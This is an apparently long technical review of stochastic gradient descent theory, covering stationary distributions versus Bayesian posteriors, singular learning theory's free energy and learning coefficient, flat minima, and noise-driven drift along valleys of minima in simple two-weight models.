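Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, used the many-parameter version of this calculation to compare SGD with a Bayesian posterior. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the SDE can replace the discrete update, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl with a positive definite Hessian H. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian whose covariance V solves

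HV + VH = (η/B)·Σ.

Suppose the loss is the negative log posterior divided by the number of examples N. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−N·L), with covariance H⁻¹/N near the minimum. If the noise is isotropic, Σ = s²·I, the stationary distribution of SGD is a Gibbs measure with density proportional to exp(−L/τ), where τ = ηs²/(2B) is the effective temperature. The posterior has temperature 1/N, so the two distributions agree when the learning rate η is 2B/(N·s²), which is 0.004 for N = 50,000, B = 100 and s² = 1.

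When the noise is not isotropic, Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The formula for it is the same, except that the average noise variance over all directions replaces s². In linear regression on a wine-quality data set, the measured covariance of the weights closely matched the SDE's prediction.

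Even the best learning rate can give a poor match to the posterior. With label noise, SGD spreads equally in all curved directions, while the posterior spreads more in directions of low curvature. For curvatures of 1 and 100, the posterior variances differ by a factor of 100, but the SGD variances are equal. Mandt and colleagues show that modifying SGD to multiply every gradient by the matrix (2B/N)·Σ⁻¹ removes the mismatch under their assumptions.

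The argument fails at a degenerate minimum, where some direction has no curvature. In that direction, the equation for V reduces to 0 = (noise variance). This has no solution if the noise variance is positive, because nothing pulls the weights back, and every V satisfies it if the variance is zero. Mandt and colleagues exclude both cases by requiring H and Σ to have full rank. They suggest adding weak isotropic noise if Σ lacks full rank, but that turns SGD into something closer to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler with deliberately added noise.

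Liu and colleagues also assume a full-rank Hessian, on the grounds that practitioners usually add a small penalty on the squared weights, which gives every direction some curvature. This guarantees a stationary distribution in the quadratic model, but training may be unable to reach it. With a curvature of 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient reduces the displacement from the minimum by only one part in 100,000 per step.

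The assumption of constant noise also fails at the crossing in model A with c = 0, because the standard deviation of the label-noise gradient is proportional to the distance from the origin. The posterior isn't Gaussian there either, because the low-loss region is cross-shaped.

### Why the stationary distribution is usually not a Gibbs measure

A bowl with curvatures h₁ and h₂ and noise variances s₁² and s₂² along the same axes has the stationary density

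p ∝ exp(−(B/η)·(h₁x₁²/s₁² + h₂x₂²/s₂²)).

This is a Gibbs measure for a different loss, in which each curvature is divided by the noise variance in its direction. With label noise, this new loss has the same curvature in every direction, however elongated the original was. Chaudhari and Soatto studied the general case in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017). In their analysis, SGD minimises the average of some potential together with an entropy term, but that potential equals the training loss only when the noise is isotropic.

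Noise that varies with position has a different effect. For one weight with noise variance s²(x)/B, the stationary density of the SDE is

p(x) ∝ (1/s²(x))·exp(−(2B/η)·∫ L′/s² dx).

On a stretch where the loss is constant, p is proportional to 1/s²(x). If the noise variance in the left half of that stretch is four times that in the right half, a run spends four times as long in the right half, because the weights move more slowly where there is less noise. A Gibbs measure would give both halves equal probability.

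Even linear regression with one weight shows how far this can go. With Gaussian inputs of variance one and one example per batch, an error x in the weight gives the loss ½·x² and the noise variance σ² + 2x². The formula then yields

p(x) ∝ (σ² + 2x²)^(−1 − 1/(2η)).

A Gibbs measure for this loss would be Gaussian at any temperature, whereas this density falls off only as a power of x.

With two or more weights, the density can also be constant while the runs keep circulating. Take curvatures of 1 and 3 for x₁ and x₂, a noise variance of one for each, and a positive correlation r between the two noises. The stationary variances are η/(2B) and η/(6B), and the covariance is rη/(4B). Noise mostly pushes the weights along the diagonal, towards (+, +) or (−, −). The steeper coordinate x₂ then decays faster than x₁, so the weights tend to return along the x₁ axis. The runs therefore circulate clockwise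 when x₂ is drawn upwards. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, this circulation vanishes exactly when ΣH = HΣ, which means that noise and curvature share their main directions.

Physicists call such a state a non-equilibrium steady state, because the divergence of J is zero but J is not zero everywhere, as equilibrium would require. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* names degeneracy as a second possible source of circulating currents, besides uneven noise. In deep networks, Chaudhari and Soatto found noise covariances with a rank as low as 1 per cent of the number of dimensions, and they argue that the most likely paths resemble closed loops rather than Brownian motion around a critical point. Part of their evidence is a Fourier analysis of weight trajectories, but slow drift along a valley also produces strong low frequencies, so one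 cannot tell from the spectrum alone that the paths close.

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) treats irreversibility as a force. It derives a preference for trajectories with a low rate of entropy production, a quantity that compares the probability of a path with that of the same path run backwards. This force leaves rotational symmetries intact but generally breaks symmetries that change distances. Rescaling in model A changes distances, so a training algorithm can behave differently at different points on the hyperbola even though the loss is the same at all of them.

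Exact results without the isotropic approximation exist for diagonal linear networks, which amount to many copies of model A, one for each input coordinate. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reports that these networks' stationary distributions show phase transitions and broken ergodicity, meaning the long-run behaviour can depend on where a run starts.

Without label noise, the diffusion may converge to a single point instead of spreading out. *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent* (Lugosi and Nualart, 2024) studies the SDE for losses that can reach zero on every example. It gives conditions on the starting point and η under which a path converges, with positive probability and at an exponential rate, to some point of the minimum set. For deep linear networks with suitable initial weights, a small enough η makes this probability arbitrarily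 close to one. As in discrete SGD, a path that reaches zero loss stays there, so every point of the minimum set has its own stationary distribution, concentrated at that point. The Fokker–Planck equation therefore cannot determine which point a run reaches without the starting point.

### Minima flatter than a parabola

The loss x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but its gradient still pushes the weight back toward it. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, prove how SGD behaves at such a minimum. Let κ be the flatness exponent, so that the loss rises as the κ-th power of the distance from the minimum and the restoring force as the power κ − 1. An ordinary quadratic bowl has κ = 2. They write m for this exponent, but this report uses m for the multiplicity.

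As η goes to zero, the stationary distribution of SGD spreads over a distance of order η^(1/κ). Divided by this scale, the weights converge in distribution to the stationary state of an SDE with the leading part of the restoring force and constant noise. For one weight with loss |x|^κ/κ and noise variance s²/B, that state has density

p(x) ∝ exp(−2B·|x|^κ/(κ·η·s²)),

which is Gaussian only for κ = 2. A separate theorem bounds how quickly SGD forgets its starting point. In a suitable distance, the distributions of two sets of runs with different starting points approach each other by at least a factor 1 − c·η^(κ−1) per step, where c is a positive constant that depends on the problem.

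| At η = 0.01 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the spread, η^(1/κ) | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Guaranteed contraction per step | 1 − 0.01·c | 1 − 0.000001·c |
| Steps for noise alone to cover that scale | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Limiting shape | Gaussian | flatter top, thinner tails |

The third row is a rough estimate that leaves out constants. Each step adds a variance of order η², so the noise needs about η^(2/κ−2) steps to cover the distance. For κ = 4 this is far below the million or so steps estimated from the contraction factor, so the theorem may greatly understate the actual speed.

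For example, Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee estimate the median of a distribution whose density vanishes at the median, which makes the loss flat there. For κ = 4, they predict that z = x/η^(1/4) has a stationary density proportional to exp(−2z⁴). When they confined the weight to a finite grid and computed its stationary distribution exactly, the distribution approached this prediction as η shrank. With two independent weights, one with κ = 2 and one with κ = 4, the fluctuations of the first become negligible compared with those of the second as η shrinks.

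The average loss is less sensitive to flatness than the distance from the minimum is. In the one-weight density above, the average loss exceeds its minimum by ηs²/(2Bκ), which is the effective temperature divided by κ. The local learning coefficient λ is 1/κ for the loss |x|^κ, so the average excess loss caused by the noise is λ times the effective temperature.

The connection depends on the theorem's strong assumptions of a convex loss with a single isolated minimum and, for κ above 2, noise that does not vanish at that minimum. Model B has quartic walls beside the line w1 = 0, but that whole line is the minimum, and label noise produces no gradient noise on it, so the scale η^(1/4) doesn't carry over.

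### Where discrete SGD departs from the diffusion

Ignashin and colleagues propose thinking of SGD as noiseless descent on a landscape that changes with every batch. The curvature then fluctuates as well as the slope. In their simplest model, the loss on a batch is G·x + ½·K·x², where the slope G has mean zero and variance d, and the curvature K has mean h and variance Γ. The stationary variance of discrete SGD is

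V = ηd/(h·(2 − ηh) − ηΓ), finite only if ηΓ < h·(2 − ηh).

The SDE gives instead

V = ηd/(2h − ηΓ), finite whenever ηΓ < 2h.

Between the two thresholds, the diffusion predicts a finite spread while the variance of SGD grows exponentially.

In the one-weight regression with Gaussian inputs and single-example batches, h = 1 and Γ = 2. With these values, the variance of SGD stays finite only for η < 2/3, but the variance of the diffusion stays finite for all η < 1. At η = 0.8, the SDE predicts V = 2σ², whereas each step of SGD multiplies the variance by at least 1.32, so it grows without bound.

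Ignashin and colleagues trace the discrepancy to a term of order η², proportional to the second derivative of (L′)²·p, that the standard Fokker–Planck equation omits. The error comes from treating the steps as continuous, although the title of their paper suggests that Brownian noise is at fault. If the steps keep their size η and Gaussian noise with the same covariance at every x replaces the batch noise, the variance follows the same recursion as in SGD and diverges at the same threshold. Expanding the SDE's solution to second order over the full time η recovers part of the missing term. The remainder is exactly the drift correction −½η·L″·L′ in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*. Ignashin and colleagues accept the diffusion in the limit of very small steps.

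Their experiments show that the difference is measurable at ordinary learning rates. They started 50 runs from the same point in a NanoGPT language model with 6.6 million parameters, trained on WikiText-2, and tracked the variance along the 20 steepest directions at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The variance levelled off at a value that hardly depended on curvature and grew in proportion to η, as expected if noise is proportional to curvature. The diffusion model underestimated this value, and by more as η increased. After they estimated one constant at the lowest learning rate, the discrete formula fitted the results at all three.

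Some evidence also supports the SDE. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) notes that such equations can break down at large learning rates, but cites several studies in which they closely tracked the corresponding optimisers, on architectures from fully connected networks to vision transformers. These results need not conflict, because an SDE can match the overall course of training and still be wrong in the steepest directions, where ηh is largest.

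In nearly flat directions, Ignashin and colleagues find no stationary state over the period they observed. Their formula for the variance after n steps is approximately γ·η²·n·(h + ε), where γ is a constant and ε is the noise that remains when the curvature is zero. This linear growth is consistent with the Brownian model, since the variance of a Brownian motion without a restoring force also grows linearly, but it is a reason to doubt that SGD reaches a stationary distribution. With η = 0.01, s² = 1 and B = 10, the standard deviation in a flat direction would be 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 1 after 100,000.

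The prediction requires ε to be positive. Under label noise, ε is zero on the hyperbola of model A, so the weights do not spread along it at this order. The evidence for linear growth comes from a small model trained on Shakespeare, for which computing the full Hessian was feasible. The larger experiment tested only steep directions. Other work finds anomalous diffusion in SGD, in which the variance does not grow linearly.

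### When the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls training

According to the SDE, doubling both η and B leaves the result unchanged. In *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) worked out when this is true for a perceptron, a classifier that depends on a weighted sum of its inputs. They trained it with the hinge loss on labels assigned by another perceptron. The hinge loss is zero for an example once the output has the correct sign and is more than a set margin away from zero. Training starts from zero weights and ends when every example meets the margin.

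| Regime | Where it occurs | What sets the size of the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | small B, η/B well above the margin | η/B and the number of examples |
| First-step-dominated | large B and η | η |
| Gradient descent | η/B below roughly the margin | the margin, with little effect from noise |

In the noise-dominated regime, noise keeps the weights that are irrelevant to the task at a size proportional to η/B. To classify all P examples correctly, including those closest to the boundary, the relevant weight must be larger than these by a factor of about P^γ. The final weights therefore have a size of about (η/B)·P^γ. But the first step alone produces weights whose size is proportional to η. Once B exceeds a critical value of order P^γ, these are larger than the weights the noise would produce, and the ratio η/B no longer controls the outcome.

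The exponent γ is larger when more examples lie near the boundary, so noise dominates up to larger batch sizes on harder tasks. If the density of examples falls linearly to zero at the boundary, γ is ½. The critical batch size for 8,192 examples is then about 90, up to a constant factor, and it doubles when the number of examples quadruples. In fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes and a critical batch size that grows as a power of P.

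They call η/B a temperature but note that it is not a thermodynamic one, because training generally ends before the weights reach equilibrium. In the perceptron, an SDE that assumes fresh data at every step describes the run until the number of examples that still miss the margin falls to about the number of input dimensions. After that, the finite training set matters, and the gradient and its noise both vanish once every example meets the margin. The diffusion model can therefore be accurate for most of a run even if the weights never come near the model's stationary distribution.

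## Which minima an equilibrium distribution favours

An equilibrium distribution describes where the weights would spend their time if training never ended, regardless of the path they took. For Langevin dynamics, this distribution is the Gibbs measure, with density proportional to exp(−β·L(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. SGD usually has a different equilibrium and may never reach it. The Gibbs measure still matters because it equals the Bayesian posterior when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the prior is flat and β equals the number of examples. Minima with equal loss have equal density under the Gibbs measure, so the region around one can be more probable than the region around another only if it contains a larger volume of low-loss parameters.

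### Deriving the free energy

Take a region whose lowest loss is Lmin, and let V(ε) be the volume of its parameters with loss within ε of Lmin. If the prior is flat, V(ε) is proportional to the chance that randomly chosen weights come that close to the optimum, which is how *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* introduces the subject. The region's total Gibbs weight Z(β) is the integral of exp(−β·L). Grouping the parameters by their loss turns it into

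Z(β) = exp(−β·Lmin)·∫ exp(−s)·V(s/β) ds from 0 to ∞.

The factor exp(−s) means that only parameters within a few multiples of 1/β of the lowest loss contribute much. For large β we can therefore insert the volume law V(ε) ~ C·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1), which gives

Z(β) ≈ exp(−β·Lmin)·C·Γ(λ+1)·β^(−λ)·(log β)^(m−1),

where Γ(λ+1) is a constant. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this:

F ≈ β·Lmin + λ·log β − (m−1)·log log β − log(C·Γ(λ+1)).

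Watanabe's theorem is the version for n random examples:

F = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded random term,

where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples and w₀ is a minimum of the population loss. The difficulty in proving it is that the landscape itself now depends on the data. Near the minimum set, though, the random differences between Lₙ and the population loss affect only the bounded term.

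The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, a closed and bounded parameter region, a real-analytic log-likelihood, and a prior that is positive at the most degenerate minima. It also requires that the difference in loss between w and w₀ on a single example have variance at most a constant times its mean. Under mild conditions, this holds whenever the model contains the true distribution. For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. The online notes *Singular Learning Theory* describe λ as the replacement for d/2 in that criterion's complexity penalty.

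Suppose two regions have the same lowest loss and n is one million. If λ is smaller by 1 in one region, that region's posterior weight is a million times larger. If m is larger by 1, the weight is about 14 times larger. A larger C also increases the weight, but by a factor that does not depend on n.

On the hyperbola of model A with c = 1, λ and m are the same at every point, so only C varies. The Gibbs weight per unit length is proportional to 1/√(w1² + w2²), the inverse square root of the curvature. The point (1, 1) therefore has about seven times the weight of (10, 0.1), and lowering the temperature doesn't change that ratio. But the far parts of the curve are so long that each doubling of w1 adds the same total weight. The total over an unbounded hyperbola is therefore infinite, and no Gibbs measure exists unless something confines w1 and w2, such as a penalty on their size.

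### Trading accuracy against volume

Two basins with different losses can exchange places as data accumulate. Suppose the first basin has a loss lower by 0.001 per example, while the second has a λ lower by 10. Ignoring the other terms, they have equal free energy when

0.001·n = 10·log n,

which happens near n = 117,000. At 10,000 examples the posterior favours the second, broader basin by more than 10³⁵ to one. At 200,000 it favours the more accurate one by more than 10³³ to one. The odds pass from 99 to 1 in one direction to 99 to 1 in the other over only about 10,000 examples. Singular learning theorists call such a switch a phase transition.

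The crossover point given by the formula is uncertain. If C is a thousand times larger in one basin than in the other, the crossover moves by about 7,600 examples. Chance differences between data sets have a larger effect. When the more accurate basin contains the truth, the difference in loss on a single example has a standard deviation of about √(2·0.001), or 0.045. Over 117,000 examples, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 15 units of free energy, enough to move the crossover by some 17,000 examples either way.

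In a large network, C can outweigh the λ term. Suppose one basin is 10 per cent narrower than another in each of 10,000 directions. Its volume is then 0.9^10,000 times the other's, which raises its free energy by 1,054 units, whereas a λ gap of 10 contributes 117 units at the crossover. If the losses are equal, the difference in λ·log n eventually exceeds the difference in C, but only when the number of examples has 46 digits.

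### How slowly weight gathers at a crossing

The crossing in model A with c = 0 has the same λ as the rest of the axes and differs from them only in m. Its advantage therefore grows only logarithmically. Take a density proportional to exp(−β·w1²·w2²) on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. (Since the loss in model A contains a factor of ½, β here is half the inverse temperature. With label noise of variance one, β = 10⁶ corresponds to two million examples.) When β·r⁴ is well above one, the share of the weight within r of the origin in both coordinates is

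1 − 2·log(1/r)/(½·log β + 0.98).

For comparison, the density for model B is proportional to exp(−β·w1⁴·w2²) on the same square.

| β | Model A: share within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates | Model B: share within 0.1 of the line w1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 3% | 21% |
| 10⁴ | 18% | 55% |
| 10⁶ | 42% | 86% |
| 10⁸ | 55% | 96% |
| 10¹² | 69% | 99.6% |

For 90 per cent of the weight to lie inside the strip in model B, β must be about 4 million, compared with about 10³⁹ for the small square in model A. The gap arises mainly because the weight outside shrinks faster in model B, although the strip also covers a larger area than the square. In model B, the line w1 = 0 has λ = 1/4 and the other axis has λ = 1/2, so the weight outside the strip shrinks as β^(−1/4). In model A, the weight outside the square shrinks only as 1/log β.

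In model B, the share of probability near the crossing stops growing once the probability has moved to the line. In the limit, the density along the line is proportional to 1/√|w2|, so it is higher near the crossing, but the share within 0.1 of the crossing settles at about 32 per cent instead of approaching 100 per cent.

Even in model A, the concentration depends on c being exactly zero. If the density is instead exp(−β·(w1·w2 − c)²) for a small positive c, the crossing becomes a hyperbola, which looks like a crossing only while β is below about 1/c². For c = 0.01 this limit is 10⁴, where even the exact crossing would hold only 18 per cent of the weight in the small square, so the nearly singular landscape stops resembling the singular one before the singular point has had much effect. As β grows, the share in that square tends to one third for c = 0.001 and to one half for c = 0.0001.

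### The random-walk picture

One informal argument that singular points attract SGD does not use volume. It considers a walker on a network of nodes that moves to a random neighbour at each step. In the long run, the walker visits each node in proportion to its number of neighbours. If two lines of nodes cross, the node at the crossing has four neighbours and every other node has two, so the walker visits the crossing twice as often as any other node. If three lines cross, it visits the crossing three times as often. Proponents liken late training to such a walk, in which random batches move the weights among equally good solutions, and conclude that the weights get trapped at crossings.

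The visit counts are correct, but the effect disappears as the nodes become denser. If two rings of N nodes share one node, the neighbour counts add up to 4N, so the shared node has 4/(4N) = 1/N of the probability. That is 10 per cent for N = 10 and 0.1 per cent for N = 1,000. The probability of being in any fixed stretch around the crossing approaches that stretch's share of the total length. The continuous limit is Brownian motion on a figure of eight, whose long-run distribution is uniform, including at the crossing.

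A second version lets the walker leave the minimum set and move in two dimensions on the loss

L(x₀, x₁) = a·min((x₀ − b)², (x₁ − b)²).

This has two straight valleys that cross at (b, b). Unlike the valleys in model A, they have the same width everywhere. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a cross with arms of width 2·√(ε/a), and its area scales as ε^(1/2) with no logarithmic factor. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1 even at the crossing, and the Gibbs measure assigns weight there only in proportion to the length of valley nearby, minus a small correction for the overlap of the arms.

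Simulated Brownian motion on this loss nevertheless spent far more time near the crossing than the Gibbs measure predicts. Exact Langevin dynamics cannot produce such an excess, because the Gibbs measure is its stationary distribution. Escape through a boundary cannot explain it either, because the simulated surface wrapped around at its edges. The cause could be too large a time step, too short a run or a mismatch in temperature, but it is not known which.

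In a later simulation on the same kind of loss, gradient descent with a little added noise started from random points, and the weights tended to end up away from the crossing. The geometry alone explains this. Descent moves only the coordinate that is closer to its valley, so the weights end up in one of the valleys, at a distance from the crossing equal to the larger of their two starting distances. Few starting points are close to both valleys, and the density of arrivals at distance r from the crossing is proportional to r. Only slow motion along the valleys could even this out. With more noise, the crossing was favoured again.

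The proponents warn that the picture is hand-waving and should not be taken too seriously as a model of SGD. They say the proper approach is to consider the volume of parameters at each level of loss. In model A, volume favours the crossing because the valleys widen as they approach it, and the fact that two valleys meet there would not be enough on its own.

### What singularities add to a volume argument

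An online exchange under *My impression of singular learning theory* concerns how much of this is specific to singular learning theory. The post starts from a finite set of parameter settings, as on a computer with limited precision, and assumes that SGD settles into a Gibbs measure over them. The probability of ending with a given function is then proportional to exp(−β × loss) times the number of settings that produce it. A function that many settings produce takes few bits to specify once the architecture is known, so the post treats it as simple. The post's question is what the algebraic geometry adds to this account.

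A commenter replied that the idea of a bias towards functions with many parameter settings dates to the 1990s. On this reading, singular learning theory adds the claim that low-loss volume clusters at singular points as the tolerance shrinks. The commenter could see why SGD would be drawn to broad basins in general, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to places where several basins intersect.

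Another effectively used model A with c = 0. All points on the two axes compute the zero function, so counting settings per function does not distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), although singular learning theory does. The original poster answered that many settings near the origin compute functions that are almost zero, and that these become the zero function once functions are rounded to some resolution. To show that the origin then dominates, the poster put the weights on a grid of spacing ε, rounded the product w1·w2 to multiples of η, and compared the settings near the origin with those further out along the axes.

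The qualitative idea is right, but the estimate is wrong. The disc of radius about √η around the origin contains roughly η/ε² grid points. The arms contain about (η/ε²)·log(1/√η), not the √η/ε given by the poster's sum. The logarithmic factor is the same one that appears in the area of model A's crossing. The arms therefore contain more points than the disc, by a factor that grows as the rounding becomes finer. For tolerance |w1·w2| ≤ 0.001, the central square with half-width √0.001 holds about 13 per cent of the area, and for a tolerance of one millionth the corresponding square holds 7 per cent. The origin is favoured only in the sense that a neighbourhood of fixed size gains weight, at the slow rate already calculated.

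The poster also took the limit in which η/ε² goes to zero, where the grid is too coarse to resolve the disc. Only points exactly on the axes round to zero, and each counts once, so the origin is no more probable than any other of these points.

The two sides agreed that their accounts differ in scope. The post predicts which function a network learns, while singular learning theory also predicts which of the parameter settings for that function the network reaches. The original poster doubted that the choice of parameter setting mattered for generalisation. The commenter with the two-weight example suggested that it could matter if training stops early. An error of 0.01 in each weight changes the product by about 0.01 near (0, 1) but by only 0.0001 near the origin, which is the singular point, so a run heading for the origin would have a better function when it stopped.

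The poster also argued that if the behaviour of smooth functions at ever finer scales were essential to generalisation, networks should generalise worse when engineers store their weights with fewer bits, which the poster considered a poor prediction. This argument has some force against the strict limit, but much less against the volume law at moderate tolerances, where rounding the weights hardly changes the low-loss region.

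Few people questioned the Gibbs measure at first. The post treats it as a basic consequence of Langevin dynamics. When a commenter asked for a derivation, the poster acknowledged that uneven noise makes a rigorous one difficult but expected the effect to be negligible in practice. Others correctly pointed out that gradient noise is not constant and that noise which varies with position would give a different equilibrium, as the stationary densities for uneven noise show.

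The poster then checked the original theory against realistic numbers, and the result counts against it. The check used the learning rate at which SGD with isotropic noise matches the Bayesian posterior, 2B/(N·s²), and set the noise variance s² to one over the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, the formula gives a learning rate of 100,000. The poster called this a pretty bad prediction and concluded that the theoretical model probably leaves out something important. At a realistic rate such as 0.0001, the implied β is a billion times the number of tokens. An equilibrium at that β would concentrate on singular points far more than the posterior does, but noise that weak would take much longer than any training run to spread the weights along a valley.

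### Is the large-data limit relevant?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* objects to using the infinite-data limit to explain generalisation. Classical statistical learning theory already guarantees that a well-behaved learner will generalise with unlimited data. The puzzle is why neural networks generalise from little data relative to the range of functions they can express, and a formula for n going to infinity does not directly address this.

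*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's theorem but notes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and that in the worst case the formula becomes accurate only once n is exponentially large in some power of that number. The post says the worst case often doesn't occur, but gives two examples where the singular description would probably break down at realistic scales.

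The first is the factorisation of a large matrix into two smaller ones, W = W_L·W_R. Singular learning theory applies cleanly if the smaller singular values of W (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and n is well above the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. But in trained networks, most singular values fall gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose α = 0.4 and we keep the first 100 components. The hundredth is clearly detectable only when n is far above 39.8, up to a constant, while the next can be treated as zero only when n is far below 40.1. No amount of data satisfies both conditions, because there is no clear gap between the singular values, and this is true even for modest matrices.

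The second is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The post cites a calculation for wide networks in which each unit draws its incoming weights from a common distribution. The leading part of the free energy then comes from an integral over that distribution, and the result need not be rational, whereas the λ of a singularity always is. According to the post, experiments with approximately Bayesian training confirm the calculation. This is evidence about wide networks at finite n, so it does not contradict the theorem, which concerns a fixed network as n grows.

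*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* tries to make the objection precise with a network whose landscape is exactly singular. It has one input x, 128 tanh units without biases, and one output

f(x) = Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢ·x).

Its 256 weights have to reproduce the zero function on standard Gaussian inputs. Setting all 128 outgoing weights aᵢ to zero achieves this for any incoming weights bᵢ, so λ is at most 128/2 = 64. The post takes 64 to be the exact value.

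To see what happens at finite n, the post measures λ̂, an estimate of λ at a particular temperature. In the notation of the free energy,

λ̂ = β·(average loss under the Gibbs measure − Lmin),

which tends to λ as β goes to infinity. At the crossing in model A, for instance, λ̂ is about 0.44 at β = 10⁶ and approaches 0.5 only logarithmically.

For the tanh network, the average loss is a sum of squared coefficients when f is written in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs. Because tanh is smooth, the coefficients of the higher polynomials are tiny. A coefficient whose square is far below 1/n has no noticeable effect on the posterior, so the data constrain only the first few combinations of weights. The number of coefficients that do affect the posterior grows roughly as (log n)². If each one constrains the weights independently, λ̂ should grow as (log n)² and the free energy as (log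 n)³, whereas in Watanabe's formula λ̂ is constant and the free energy is proportional to log n. In a sampling experiment, λ̂ did grow about quadratically in log β. The post extrapolates that λ̂ would reach 64 only with an astronomical amount of data.

The value 64 is wrong, which undermines that extrapolation. Let all the incoming weights shrink to size t. Since tanh(bx) = bx − (bx)³/3 + …, the output becomes a series with terms of order t, t³, t⁵ and so on, whose coefficients depend on the sums Σaᵢbᵢ, Σaᵢbᵢ³, Σaᵢbᵢ⁵ and their successors. Choose t so that everything after the first j terms falls within the tolerance, which means t^(2j+1) ≈ √ε, and restrict the outgoing weights so that the first j sums nearly cancel. Shrinking the incoming weights reduces the volume by t^128, and the cancellations reduce it by a further t^(j²+j). Together these give

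λ ≤ (128 + j² + j)/(4j + 2).

The bound is 64 at j = 0, as in the post, 21.7 at j = 1, and about 5.65 at j = 11, where it is smallest. For a network with h units, this minimum grows roughly as ½·√h, not as h/2. Gerraty, a doctoral candidate in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, seems to have raised a similar problem in a comment about an upper bound for λ, probably in reply to this post.

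The correction greatly reduces the data that the quadratic law would require, because λ̂ has to reach only 5.65 instead of 64, so log n can be smaller by a factor of about 3.4. If the law had required 10³⁰ examples, it would now require about 10⁹, and 10⁸⁰ would become about 10²⁴. The example therefore no longer shows that the limit is out of reach for a small network, although the limit may still be out of reach.

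The measurements call for some caution. The post acknowledges that sampling at low temperature is notoriously finicky and that its quadratic law is a conjecture. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the convergence guarantees for common stochastic-gradient samplers rest on assumptions that degenerate landscapes probably violate.

The more general objection, which does not depend on the number 64, is that at any finite β, λ̂ reflects the widths of the low-loss region as well as the exponent at its most singular point. In a high-dimensional network, small differences in width multiply. *Learning zero* therefore accepts λ̂ as a useful measure of effective degeneracy but rejects reading it as a property of a singularity. It predicts that singularities matter at particular, fairly coarse scales and in low-dimensional parts of a network, such as the few frequencies used for modular addition.

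Measuring λ̂ over a range of temperatures can help distinguish the two readings. If one singularity determines the volume, λ̂ should stay nearly constant while β changes by several orders of magnitude, apart from a small logarithmic correction when m > 1. Steady growth with log β, as in the tanh experiment, means the measurement has not reached that regime. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* claims that λ̂ fails to level off in regimes of practical interest, but gives no measurements to support this.

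## How noise moves SGD along a smooth set of minima

On the hyperbola of model A with c = 1, every point has the same λ, and a Gibbs measure spreads its probability over the whole curve. SGD with label noise instead slides along the curve until the two weights are equal and then stays near that point. It slides even though the gradient noise on the hyperbola acts only across the valley and averages to zero.

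### Fast relaxation and slow drift

Near a smooth set of minima, SGD moves on two time scales. The gradient pulls the weights back toward the set in roughly 1/(ηh) steps, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature across the set, while fresh noise keeps pushing them away. No restoring force acts along the set, so even a tiny systematic push in that direction accumulates over many steps.

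The excursions across the valley provide that push. With label noise and a small learning rate, their variance is ησ²/(2B) everywhere along the valley, so the average excess loss, ησ²h/(4B), is lower where the valley is wider. On average, the loss at the displaced weights therefore slopes slightly downward along the valley, towards lower curvature.

Each step moves the weights by η times that slope, which is itself proportional to η, so covering a distance of order one takes about B/(η²σ²) steps. For η = 0.01, h = 2 and σ²/B = 1, the weights settle onto the valley floor in about 50 steps but need about 10,000 to move that distance along it.

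### An exact identity in model A

In model A the drift follows from a few lines of algebra. Let b be the residual times the input, averaged over the batch. The batch gradient is then b·(w2, w1), and one step of SGD is

w1 → w1 − ηb·w2, w2 → w2 − ηb·w1.

Squaring both and subtracting, the terms of first order in η cancel. What remains for Q = w1² − w2² is

Q → (1 − η²b²)·Q.

This holds exactly at every step, on or off the hyperbola and for any kind of noise. Gradient descent in continuous time keeps Q constant, so its paths are themselves hyperbolas. A finite step follows the tangent to such a path, and the tangent leaves the path on the side where |Q| is smaller, whichever way the step points. A push out of the valley and the step back therefore both reduce the imbalance between the weights. (Only a very large step, with η·|b| above √2, increases it.)

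On the curve w1·w2 = 1, the trace of the Hessian is w1² + w2² = √(Q² + 4). It falls as Q approaches 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

With label noise, the average of b² on the hyperbola is σ²/B, so Q loses a fraction η²σ²/B per step. The second column of the table follows from this rate with η = 0.1, σ = 1, one example per batch and inputs of +1 or −1. The starting point is (4, 0.25), where the trace is 16.06 and Q is 15.94, and Q loses 1 per cent per step.

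| Steps | Trace if Q loses 1% per step | Trace with the correction for a large step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

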